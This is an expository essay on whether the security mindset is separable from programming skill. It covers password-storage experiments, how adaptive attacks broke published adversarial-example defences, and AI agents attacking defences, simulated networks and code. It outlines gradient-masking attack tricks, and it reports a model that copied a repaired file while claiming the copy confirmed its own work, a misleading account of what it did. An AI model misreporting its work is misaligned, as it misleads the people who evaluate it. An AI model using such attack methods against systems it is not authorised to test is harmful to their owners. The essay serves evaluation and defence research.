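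Their other measure of reflection was a set of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how much a ball costs if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. In the original research, 17 percent of people got all three of the classic questions right, compared with 78 percent of the freelancers. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some freelancers asked a chatbot, since ChatGPT solved six of the seven questions when the researchers tried it.

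Ivory and colleagues also found that neither programming experience nor cybersecurity knowledge predicted puzzle scores. They had predicted both results and treat them as support for the idea that people miss traps regardless of what they know. But a sample of 37 people is too small to support that conclusion. According to their own simulations, they would have needed 144 people to detect an effect of Python experience as small as the one they saw, and about 1,500 for security experience.

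The finding that security knowledge didn't help also raises doubts about the puzzles, just as people would doubt a test of mathematical skill if mathematicians did no better on it than anyone else. Coral could reply that knowing about security isn't the same as having the mindset, and the sample may have included few specialists. Researchers could check by giving the puzzles to people who find vulnerabilities for a living. If these people scored no higher than other programmers, the puzzles would be a poor measure of security skill.

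### Storing passwords with and without being asked

The developers in the puzzle study didn't know it was about security, so a low score could mean they couldn't see the trap or weren't looking for one. Naiakshina and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. They paid 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn to spend up to a day adding a registration page to a social network for the university. The page had to save each new user's password in a database.

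The researchers told half the students that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks, toolkits for building websites. They told the other half that it was about password storage and asked them to store the passwords securely. Everyone could use the internet. The researchers then scored each program out of seven, giving points for hashing, for a salt that was long and random enough, and for a method slow enough to hinder guessing. They counted a program with six points as secure.

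None of the ten students in the first group stored the passwords securely, and all scored zero. Of the ten who had instructions, four reached six points, three protected the passwords less well, and three scored zero.

Knowing about security made little visible difference. One student rated their knowledge of secure password storage at 7 out of 7 but, without an instruction, stored the passwords as plain text. The student with the lowest self-rated security expertise of the 20 had an instruction and scored six. On average, the four successful students rated their expertise lower than the six others who had the same instruction. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the students who knew most wrote the secure code.

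The researchers had already seen signs in a pilot that the students' problem was partly disposition. After finishing the task, students filled in a questionnaire that asked about secure password storage, and some then went back to their code and added it. Naiakshina and colleagues concluded that these students had the skills but hadn't thought them necessary.

*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* reports a larger version of the experiment. Only 2 of 20 students tried to store passwords securely without being told to, compared with 14 of 20 who were told to. These results roughly match Yudkowsky's description of three kinds of programmer. About 10% tried unprompted, roughly another 60% tried when asked, and about 30% didn't try even when asked. These percentages are only estimates of how one group would divide, because the two results come from different groups of students.

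The pattern isn't limited to students. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, review later experiments by the same group in which freelancers and company developers also stored passwords more securely when told to. Yardim and colleagues then repeated the task with 21 students and 80 freelancers who could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Many used them without being asked, often copying the code they got, but participants still tended to neglect security unless the instructions mentioned it. Freelancers told to use AI and store the passwords securely did better than people who used no AI. The assistants thus helped people who were thinking about security, but didn't reliably lead others to consider it. The lab sessions took place in 2023, so later assistants may behave differently.

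One sentence of instruction raised the students' security scores, and it can't have made them better programmers. This supports a modest version of Coral's claim, that the *disposition* to think about security can be missing in people who are able to do the work. The evidence is weaker that security ability is separate from programming ability. Most students who received an instruction at least tried, and those who failed may have struggled with Java or followed outdated advice. One student used MD5, an old hash function that is too fast to protect passwords.

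In the merchant drone example, if Topaz lacks only the disposition, Amber can help by asking him what a thief would do or by giving him a checklist. If he lacks the ability, she will have to hire someone else, and Coral warns that Amber may not be able to recognise the right person. Coral allows that Topaz may be capable of ordinary paranoia but not care to apply it to his drones. She still gives up on him, because she thinks people who don't worry spontaneously "cannot do security, period." In the password experiments, a reminder was enough for some people, which is evidence against her claim for standard tasks, but on a new kind of system Amber would not know what to remind Topaz of.

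### Whether the skill can be taught

Oliveira and colleagues cite research on security consultants suggesting that a single, limited awareness programme generally has little long-term effect on developers. Ivory and colleagues likewise report that the benefits of prompting are often short-lived. Both findings fit Schneier's doubts about teaching the security mindset.

Writing a specification, a description of what a program should do, may help a little. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), developers who were asked to write one before storing passwords did slightly better than the rest. Overall, only 38 percent of participants hashed the passwords and 14 percent salted them. But when the researchers gave developers time to reflect, some realised that their solutions might not be safe. This slightly supports Coral's advice to write down the safety argument, though a specification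 is not a safety argument.

*Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* notes that educators disagree about whether they can teach a security mindset or only encourage it. Students in Kohno's university course in adversarial thinking did spot weaknesses, and one noticed that she could collect her car by giving only a last name. But students choose such courses, and those who enrol may already enjoy looking for weaknesses, so their work doesn't show how they would have thought without the course.

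Oliveira and colleagues cite a survey by Witschey and others that asked professional developers why they adopt security tools. Peer influence and regular contact with security experts mattered more than security education or natural inquisitiveness. The survey suggests that developers pick up at least some of the security mindset from the people around them, although adopting a tool is very different from finding a flaw in a new design.

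A university could properly measure the effect of teaching by randomly assigning students to a course in adversarial thinking or to another programming course of the same length. Some months later, it could give them all a task like the registration page, without mentioning security, and an ordinary programming test. If the adversarial course raised only the security scores, Coral would have good evidence that the skills are separable, and Schneier's doubts would look too strong. If neither course changed what students did unprompted, Schneier would probably be right, at least about the disposition.

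### Deadlines, incentives and badly designed functions

Much insecure software has causes unrelated to talent, and deadlines are the most familiar. In one pilot, Naiakshina and colleagues told students to expect four to five hours of work, and those who ran over became frustrated and handed in broken, insecure programs. But time pressure doesn't explain the results of the main experiment. Seven of the ten students without a security instruction got the page working, and all seven finished in under five hours of an eight-hour session. They had time to search for how to store a password, and many would have found the answer quickly.

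Incentives are another cause. Naiakshina and colleagues describe a survey by Bonneau and Preibusch of 150 websites that used passwords. Sites that held payment details generally protected passwords adequately, while the worst practices were on content sites, which had little to lose from a breach. The simpler explanation is that companies pay for security when a breach would hurt them, though the rare talent that Coral describes could also account for some of the difference, since richer companies can hire better people.

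Some developers also think security is somebody else's job. In interviews that Oliveira and colleagues cite, Xie and colleagues found professionals who understood the issues but relied on other people or processes to deal with them. That may be reasonable in a large company with a security team, but a company like Topaz's has no other team to rely on.

Badly designed functions make matters worse. A developer in an earlier study defended missing the danger in `strcpy`, an old text-copying function that can cause buffer overflows, by saying "It's not called unsafe_strcpy() or anything." Developers reasonably assume that a function in a standard library is safe to use, and if many competent people make the same mistake with a function, its designer deserves some of the blame. The Python puzzle about files relies on behaviour that exists only in Python 2.7 and earlier. The language's designers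 removed that behaviour, which protects even programmers who would never have noticed the danger.

A safer tool helps only if people use it. Half the Bonn students worked with Spring, a framework with a built-in feature for hashing and salting passwords. Three of the five Spring users who were given a security instruction used the feature and scored six, while none of the five without the instruction used it. A framework that stored passwords safely by default would have protected all ten, but Naiakshina and colleagues couldn't find one.

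Each of these is an alternative to Coral's explanation of why the internet is insecure. None of them rules out that the skills are separable, and some fit that idea rather well. For example, safe functions and default settings are valuable partly because most programmers won't look for the danger themselves.

### What the tasks leave out

The puzzles cover only a small part of security work. Each has a single trap, about 10 to 20 lines of code and a list of possible answers, one of which reveals the trap. Participants don't have to decide which files in a large codebase need attention. Small changes in the material also produced different results. As the code became more complex, the gap between ordinary and trap puzzles grew for Java but shrank for Python. Brun and colleagues speculate that Python developers were careless with code that looked simple, but the result may also depend on which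 functions the researchers chose.

Noticing a trap in a familiar function takes ordinary paranoia at most, and hashing a password on request takes even less, since the student only has to look up the recommended method. Neither the puzzles nor the password experiments gave participants much chance to show deep security. These studies therefore don't test Coral's more ambitious claim that this harder skill is also separate from intelligence and programming ability.

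The scoring in the password experiment could even have counted against security mindset. Suppose a student had pointed out that everyone at the university already has a university account, and had proposed that people use it to log in to the social network. The network would then store no passwords for a thief to steal from its database. This removes an assumption, much as Coral recommends, though the university's login system would have to be secure. Under the scoring rules, the proposal would have earned zero points because it involved neither hashing nor salting.

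## What broken defences show about machine learning researchers

Research on adversarial examples comes closer to testing deep security than the puzzles and password tasks do. For over a decade, machine learning researchers have published defences to help image classifiers resist these examples, and other researchers have tried to break the defences. The defenders are skilled engineers who chose to work on a problem about attackers, and they couldn't look up the solution.

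### How a defence gets its score

Many of these researchers use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. They limit how much an attacker may change a photograph, commonly to 8/255 (about 3 percent) of the brightness range at any pixel. Then they attack each test photograph within that limit. The percentage that the classifier still labels correctly is its *robust accuracy*. If the attack always found the worst change, robust accuracy would be 100 percent minus the adversarial risk. With a weaker attack, it is higher.

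The usual attack is *projected gradient descent*, which repeats this step:

$$x_{i+1}=\text{Proj}\big(x_i+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i,y))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the photograph after $i$ steps, $y$ is its correct label and $L$ is the loss. The *gradient*, $\nabla_x L$, shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attack changes every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and Proj moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. An ordinary classifier that labels 95 percent of clean photographs correctly gets almost none right after enough of these steps.

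### How a defence hides the gradient

A defence can earn a high score by removing the classifier's errors or by making the gradient useless to the attack. *Thermometer encoding*, which Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow presented in 2018, turned out to do the latter. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000. Since a tiny change in brightness usually doesn't change the code, the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere.

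The weakness is still there. If brightness values were spread evenly, more than half of all pixels would be close enough to a jump for an attacker to change their code within the 3 percent limit, but the attacker can't tell from the gradient which way to push them.

Buckman and colleagues knew that the ordinary attack wouldn't work on their encoding, so they wrote one for it. Against this attack, a classifier that combined the encoding with *adversarial training* (training on attacked photographs) kept 80 percent accuracy. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used a simpler attack. They ran the classifier with its real codes but replaced the jumps with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but pointed roughly the right way, and accuracy fell to 30 percent. Adversarial training alone gives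 about 50 percent, so the encoding had made the classifier weaker.

This was an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the specific defence. A similar trick defeats many defences that clean up a picture before classifying it, for instance by compressing it as a JPEG file. If the cleaning step $g$ hardly changes the picture, the attacker can pretend that it does nothing when he calculates the gradient of the classifier $f$:

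$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Randomness can also hide the gradient. If a defence resizes each picture at random, a gradient calculated for one size may not help with the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many sizes. Long chains of calculation can make the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The table gives robust accuracy for four of the defences Athalye and colleagues tested. The rows can't be compared because they use different collections of pictures and limits.

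| Defence | What hampers the attack | Builders' figure | After an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Brightness codes that jump | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding pictures from clean patches | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which redraws pictures to look more typical | A very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

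People who build a defence can hide its gradient without meaning to. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence whose last step computed $\log(\exp(y))$. This equals $y$, so the step had no mathematical effect, but rounding errors made its gradient unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the step, the defence failed.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of a hidden gradient. One is that attacks from outside work better than attacks with full access to the classifier, even though an attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can. The thermometer results had this sign. Adversarial examples that the builders made on a different classifier cut accuracy to 67 percent, while their full-access attack cut it only to 80 percent. Their own results therefore showed that the full-access attack wasn't working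 properly.

### Two rounds of re-testing

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. They covered every accepted paper that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, and their claims held up, though the better of the two, by Mądry and colleagues, still classified only 47 percent of attacked photographs correctly.

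Researchers had already seen failures like these. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Almost nobody then tested a defence against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third of defences had such tests in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences. Nearly all had been tested with adaptive attacks, but stronger attacks cut the accuracy of every one substantially, though not always to zero. One defence kept only the largest values in each layer of the network, a design its builders chose to make the gradient useless. They reported 50 percent accuracy for the version with adversarial training, after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues cut that to 0.16 percent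 by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture.

Another defence made random choices while classifying, and on each try it had a 5 to 10 percent chance of giving the wrong answer for a picture that nobody had altered. An attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly, and even at 5 percent would have a better than even chance of an error within 14 tries. The builders could fix this by averaging over more random choices, which would slow the classifier, but first they had to notice that an attacker can try more than once.

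Some mistakes were much subtler. One defence had a separate detector for each category of picture, and after the classifier named a category, that category's detector could reject the picture. The builders tested it with an attack that also tried to raise the scores of the other categories' detectors, which wasted some of the small change it was allowed to make to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one category at a time and cut the accuracy under attack from 30 to 11 percent. They had at first expected this defence to survive, and thought its builders had seemed to do everything right.

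They concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical" because they had needed only well-known tools. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found the same pattern in twelve defences for language models.

### What the builders were missing

These cases are good evidence that machine learning skill, even combined with an interest in attackers, does not make someone a reliable judge of their own defence. Ian Goodfellow, who helped invent thermometer encoding, had been the first to propose adversarial training, so he certainly knew how attacks worked. The conferences' reviewers missed the flaws too.

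The people who broke the defences were also machine learning researchers. Mądry, whose own defence survived in 2018, helped to break thirteen other defences in 2020. The attackers had to read research code, design loss functions and work out what was wrong with a gradient, work that a security expert without machine learning training could hardly have done.

Machine learning engineering skill may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for breaking these defences. If so, a company looking for people to test its defences could sensibly start with its machine learning engineers, but it would still have to find out which of them could do the job.

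The builders may also have been in a worse position to find attacks, rather than less able. A breaker sees the finished defence, needs only one attack that works, and doesn't lose a publication if the defence fails. An experiment could test this by having each team attack another team's defence. If builders could break other people's defences but not their own, they would have the ability and lack only distance from their ideas. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results, so most could at least recognise a successful attack when shown one, though that is much easier than finding one.

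Carlini took part in the 2017, 2018 and 2020 studies, which might mean that few people have this skill, or that few want to spend their careers breaking other people's defences.

### Selection, incentives and cost

The researchers who broke these defences don't seem to have singled out weak papers. Athalye and colleagues tested every paper at the conference that met their criteria. Tramèr and colleagues chose papers to illustrate different ideas and reported all thirteen results, so their sample shows how varied the failures were but can't be used to estimate a failure rate for defences in general.

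Selection also happens before publication. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence, and only two of the defences work. Every team attacks its own defence, and nine out of ten teams with a bad one find the flaw and drop it. About ten bad defences are then published alongside the two good ones, so more than 80 percent of the published defences are broken, even though 90 percent of the teams with bad ideas found the flaw. The real record is similar, with seven out of nine broken in 2018. It therefore shows that authors' own tests and peer review let many bad defences through, but not how many machine learning researchers lack the skill.

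Incentives probably matter too. A team that breaks its own defence loses a paper. Outsiders have little reason to check it, because academics don't usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). A defence's builders could therefore reasonably expect little scrutiny. From outside, it's hard to tell whether a researcher didn't think to attack her own work properly or had no reason to.

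*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that incentives favour attack research. Zhang sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. He says researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, whereas people expect a defence to withstand everything. That is a good reason to be wary of some claimed breaks, but a weak objection to these two studies, because the breakers kept to the limits the builders had set and published their code. Zhang also found slightly more papers on defence than on attack among those from ICLR, where these defences appeared, and two other leading machine learning conferences.

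Thorough attacks can take a lot of computation. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two high-end graphics processors for two days to attack one defence that cleans pictures with a *diffusion model*, a type of image generator. Computing demands are a weaker explanation for the older failures. The team behind random resizing dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and Athalye and colleagues then carried one out. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defences than testing them, and the original teams could have skipped the rebuilding because they already had working code.

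There is also a simple way to check whether an attack is too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, make a copy of the defended classifier that is certain to have adversarial examples:

1. They pick a photograph and generate random variants of it, some well within the allowed limit and some right at the edge.
2. They keep the network as it is but replace its last layer with one trained to tell the two groups apart. Every variant at the edge is now an adversarial example, because the copy labels it differently from the original photograph.
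3. They run the builders' attack on the copy.

"Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations", by Zimmermann and colleagues, proposes a check on the attacks used to test defences. The tester alters the defended model so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then runs the attack on it. If the attack finds none, it is too weak to show that the real defence works. The original attacks failed this check for 11 of 13 published defences. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. The builders could have asked what their test results would look like if the defence were bad, but before this check they had no ready-made way to find out.

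### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now have better standard tests. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes AutoAttack, a set of attacks that needs no tuning and sharply lowered the scores of many earlier defences. But neither standard tests nor checklists can replace an attacker who thinks about the particular defence. In 2020 AutoAttack covered four of the thirteen defences and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* offers a checklist but warns that a useless defence could satisfy every item.

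Some recent work tests defences properly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) compares ways of protecting AI agents that look at web-shop pages, and it includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence. Accuracy with one method, JPEG compression, fell from 40 percent to 8 percent under such an attack. The attack used the same trick as in 2018, but this time the researchers tried it before publishing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that Google also used adaptive attacks on its own protections for Gemini.

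Other researchers still make the old mistakes. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a defence that stops gradients from reaching the attacker and counts the resulting accuracy as added robustness. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, found that most work on defending AI agents uses attacks that don't adapt to the defence. *SoK* (2025), a review of defences against *backdoors* (hidden triggers planted in a model during training), found that only a small fraction had been tested against recent attacks. None of these works repeats the 2018 exercise of re-testing every eligible defence at one conference, so it's hard to say whether the failure rate has fallen. Testing of ordinary image classifiers has clearly improved since 2017, but the improvement hasn't fully carried over to newer kinds of system.

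Newer systems are also harder to test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an attack on an image classifier has a clear aim, to produce a wrong label, while researchers disagree about what counts as a harmful answer from a chatbot. They think newer language models may be getting better at resisting typical attacks while hardly improving in the worst case. Companies also update many models without saying so, which makes results hard to reproduce.

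Outsiders found most of the flaws in the image defences. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) predicts that outsiders will find flaws less often in language model defences, because language models cost more to run and attacks on them are less efficient. If so, finding flaws will depend more on how well builders can attack their own work, which the image researchers did badly.

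## What current models can do in attacking and securing software

Builders who are bad at attacking their own defences could have an AI model do it. Carlini and colleagues made the benchmark AutoAdvExBench to test how well this would work. Its tasks are the ones Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues published papers about, so a model that did them reliably would be immediately useful to researchers.

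The benchmark has 75 defences for image classifiers. Carlini and colleagues found 51 of them by filtering more than 600,000 papers down to 211 and trying to run the code for each. Most of the code still didn't work after a few hours' effort. The other 24 come from a self-study course whose teachers rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse. For each defence, an AI agent (a model that can run code, look at the results and try again) receives the code and 1,000 photographs. It has to alter the photographs within a fixed limit, and it succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half of what it was.

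Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course exercises but only six of the 51 real defences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, broke 13 of the exercises and 11 of the real defences. Agents designed for other programming benchmarks had broken none, so Carlini and colleagues wrote an agent that takes the model through four stages. The model runs the defence, finds a gradient for it, moves each photograph one step along the gradient, and then repeats that step many times. On the real defences, 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage 31 times, the second 22, the third 13 and the fourth 11.

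Many of these failures have little to do with security. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine learning toolkit, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Other failures resemble those of the human researchers. When a defence's gradient was no help in finding an attack, 3.7 Sonnet never found the right remedy. For one defence it made up a gradient by adding up the photograph's pixels, which is unrelated to what the classifier does. Giving a model the published paper that explains how to break a defence barely improved its chances.

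Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents were able to test each idea automatically, and they devised attacks on language models that beat more than 30 published methods. They did much worse without those methods to start from, but this limits them less than it might seem. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences with well-known tools, so an agent that is good at adapting other people's attacks could probably have broken many of those defences too.

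### Simulated network attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on more conventional hacking. Its hardest tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an agent has to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 tries. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around the systems that run industrial equipment.

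AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 tries and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten tries is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still lead by at least this much nearly one time in five, so its success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

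AISI also has a collection of shorter tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a single system. AISI uses them to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes an expert. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. Both models succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the collection can no longer measure the limit of their abilities.

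The ranges are easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the agent isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, though agents being tested did break into some real organisations during 2026. The agents were also allowed a lot of computation. Mythos Preview got further the more computation it used, right up to the limit, so an attacker can to some extent improve the search by buying more computation.

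An agent on a cyber range has been told to attack, so its success is evidence of ability but not of a disposition to look for attacks unprompted. It can also assume that there is a way in, because otherwise there would be no test. A security engineer reviewing a new design doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and she has to decide when she has looked hard enough.

### Code that works and code that is safe

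Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how well agents avoid leaving holes in the code they write. *Vibe coding* means describing the software you want in plain language and accepting what the model writes with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects, which average about 236,000 lines of code. They made each task as follows:

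1. They found an old change that fixed a security flaw in some feature, and went back to the version just before it.
2. They deleted the flawed feature and had a model write a request for it, describing what it should do without mentioning the flaw.
3. They gave an agent the project and the request.
4. They ran two sets of tests on the agent's code. The project's ordinary tests check whether the feature works. The others, which mostly came with the original fix, check whether the flaw is back.

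Code counts as secure only if it passes both the functional tests and the security tests, because code that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. The best agent at writing working code, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0 percent of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 11.8 percent of them. About four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests.

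These figures show that models often make security mistakes where human programmers did, but they don't show that models write less secure code than people. Zhao and colleagues only used features that a human programmer had first got wrong, so the original programmers would score 100 percent for function and zero for security. People and models would presumably both do better on a random selection of features.

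One of those traps resembles Arbital's story of the builder in the fortress. The agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its version gave the right answers, but it returned immediately if there was no usable password to check, so an outsider could learn which usernames exist by timing the replies. The safe version does the same work even without a usable password, so that it always takes about the same time.

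Zhao and colleagues also found signs that models that write more working code don't necessarily write more secure code. They compared four models on only the tasks that all of them had solved. Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote the most working code overall, had the lowest share of secure solutions, at 18.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the least, had the highest, at 30.4 percent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any agent, so the samples are small and a few tasks could change the order.

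The problem extends beyond Python to C and C++, the languages in which buffer overflows are most common. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) contains 105 tasks in these two languages. The best agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 23.8 percent of them.

### Scores in 2026

Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools for AI coding agents, has run newer models on a version of SusVibes since February 2026. Low scores are good for its business, but its method is mostly public and the scores have risen, which makes bias less of a concern. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, a leaderboard last updated around June, with results that Haynes (2026) published in September in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

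| Agent and model | Published | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | By June | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | By June | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | By June | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | September | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
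| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Differences of a few points mean little. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, Endor Labs cites 61 percent of solutions working and 10.5 percent secure, figures from the first version of *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*. The revised paper reports 57.0 and 11.8 percent, and Endor Labs' own rerun got 55.3 and 7.8 percent.

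Whether the gap is closing depends on how you measure it. From the top row to the bottom row, the difference between the rates of working code and secure code rose only slightly, from 47.5 to 49.8 points. But the share of working code that is also secure tripled, from 14 to 43 percent. That share is more useful for deciding whether to trust a solution that passes its tests.

The June leaderboard also allows a rough check on whether the skills are separable in models. Across its 21 pairs of agent and model, the rate of working code has almost no correlation, about −0.1, with the share of that code that is secure. In the Cursor agent, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved 84.9 percent of the tasks, but GPT-5.5 solved 24.0 percent of all tasks securely and Opus 4.6 solved 11.2 percent securely. The check is rough because the same models appear in several pairs, and because weaker models may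 solve mainly the easy tasks, which may also be easier to make secure. The September results suggest that newer models are improving on both measures.

GPT-5.5 is also one of the few models with published results on both attacking systems and writing secure code. It took over AISI's 32-step network in 3 of 10 attempts, and it wrote secure code for about a quarter of the tasks on which human programmers had introduced vulnerabilities. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can be a capable attacker and still regularly write insecure code.

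Haynes explains why ordinary tests miss these holes. One task involves Vyper, a programming language whose compiler once recorded an array's new length before it finished copying the array's contents. This could defeat the check that stops a program from writing past the end of the array. The fix makes the compiler copy the contents first, but every ordinary test still passes if someone restores the old order. Fable 5.1 solved this task, but 89 of its 156 working solutions had the flaw that the hidden tests look for. A user without those tests would have to inspect all 156 to find the flawed ones. Haynes estimates that this would take about $7,800 of an engineer's time, while producing the code cost $672.

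### Remembering the answer

The flaws in SusVibes and their fixes are public, so a model may have read the answers during training. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, checked the agents' solutions and confirmed 182 cases of copied or remembered fixes, 137 of them from training. Some solutions reproduced long comments from the original fix word for word. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the code elsewhere on the computer. It wrote that the copy confirmed what it had already worked out, then reproduced the copy exactly, but its log contained no earlier draft.

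Endor Labs doesn't count such solutions. The new scoring, which also corrected some errors in the security tests, cut Opus 4.8's secure score with the Claude Code agent from 23.5 to 14.5 percent. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, reports that the company discarded 38 of Opus 5's solutions and 17 of Fable 5.1's, but none of Astra's. (Compagna gives Fable 5.1 a secure score of 36.9 percent, which is one task fewer than Haynes's figure.)

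This rule is right for testing whether a model can spot a danger it hasn't encountered before, but it is too strict for a user who wants safe code. A programmer who remembers the right fix has still written a safe program. Brun and colleagues found that Python developers with better long-term memory spotted more traps, so memory may be a normal part of noticing familiar flaws. The stricter scores matter more for alignment because a new kind of system has no known fixes to remember.

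### What a reminder changes

Naiakshina and colleagues found that one sentence of instruction led some students to store passwords safely when they otherwise would have been careless. If models are like those students, better prompts would prevent many of their security mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues tested SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet using three kinds of prompt. The first included a general reminder to consider security. In the second, the agent had to start by picking the kinds of flaw most likely to affect the task from a list of every kind in the benchmark. In the third, the researchers told the agent which kind of flaw the task involved.

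| Prompt | Working solutions, of 186 | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) |
| Agent picks the likely flaws first | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) |
| Researchers name the kind of flaw | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) |

Telling the agent the kind of flaw was a large hint, but it raised the number of secure solutions by only six out of 186, which suggests that this model's trouble was mostly with ability. Results from the list-making prompt also suggest this. The agent picked about seven kinds of flaw per task, when on average there was only one to find. Even for working solutions that turned out to be insecure, its picks included 56 percent of the right kinds, so it often named the danger and then wrote code that was exposed to it. Asking it to think about security also broke some of its solutions, perhaps because it focused on the danger and neglected other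 requirements.

Claude 4 Sonnet came out in May 2025, and newer models may make better use of a hint. These results also don't measure disposition properly, because the agents in the basic condition already had a reminder and Endor Labs likewise tells its agents to follow security best practices. To see what a model does when nobody mentions security, researchers would have to run the same tasks with no reminder, as Naiakshina and colleagues did with half of their students. If a simple reminder made a large difference, developers could put one in every prompt. If it made none, the models either already think about security or can't act on the reminder, and the results with specific hints suggest the latter for Claude 4 Sonnet.

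### Why attack may improve first

Developers now train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and an automatic process strengthens whatever it did when it succeeded. This works best when a computer can tell success from failure. Carlini and colleagues point out that breaking an image defence is easy to check in this way, because anyone can run the classifier on the altered photographs and count the mistakes. The count doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the alterations. Taking over a simulated network or retrieving a hidden file is just as easy to check.

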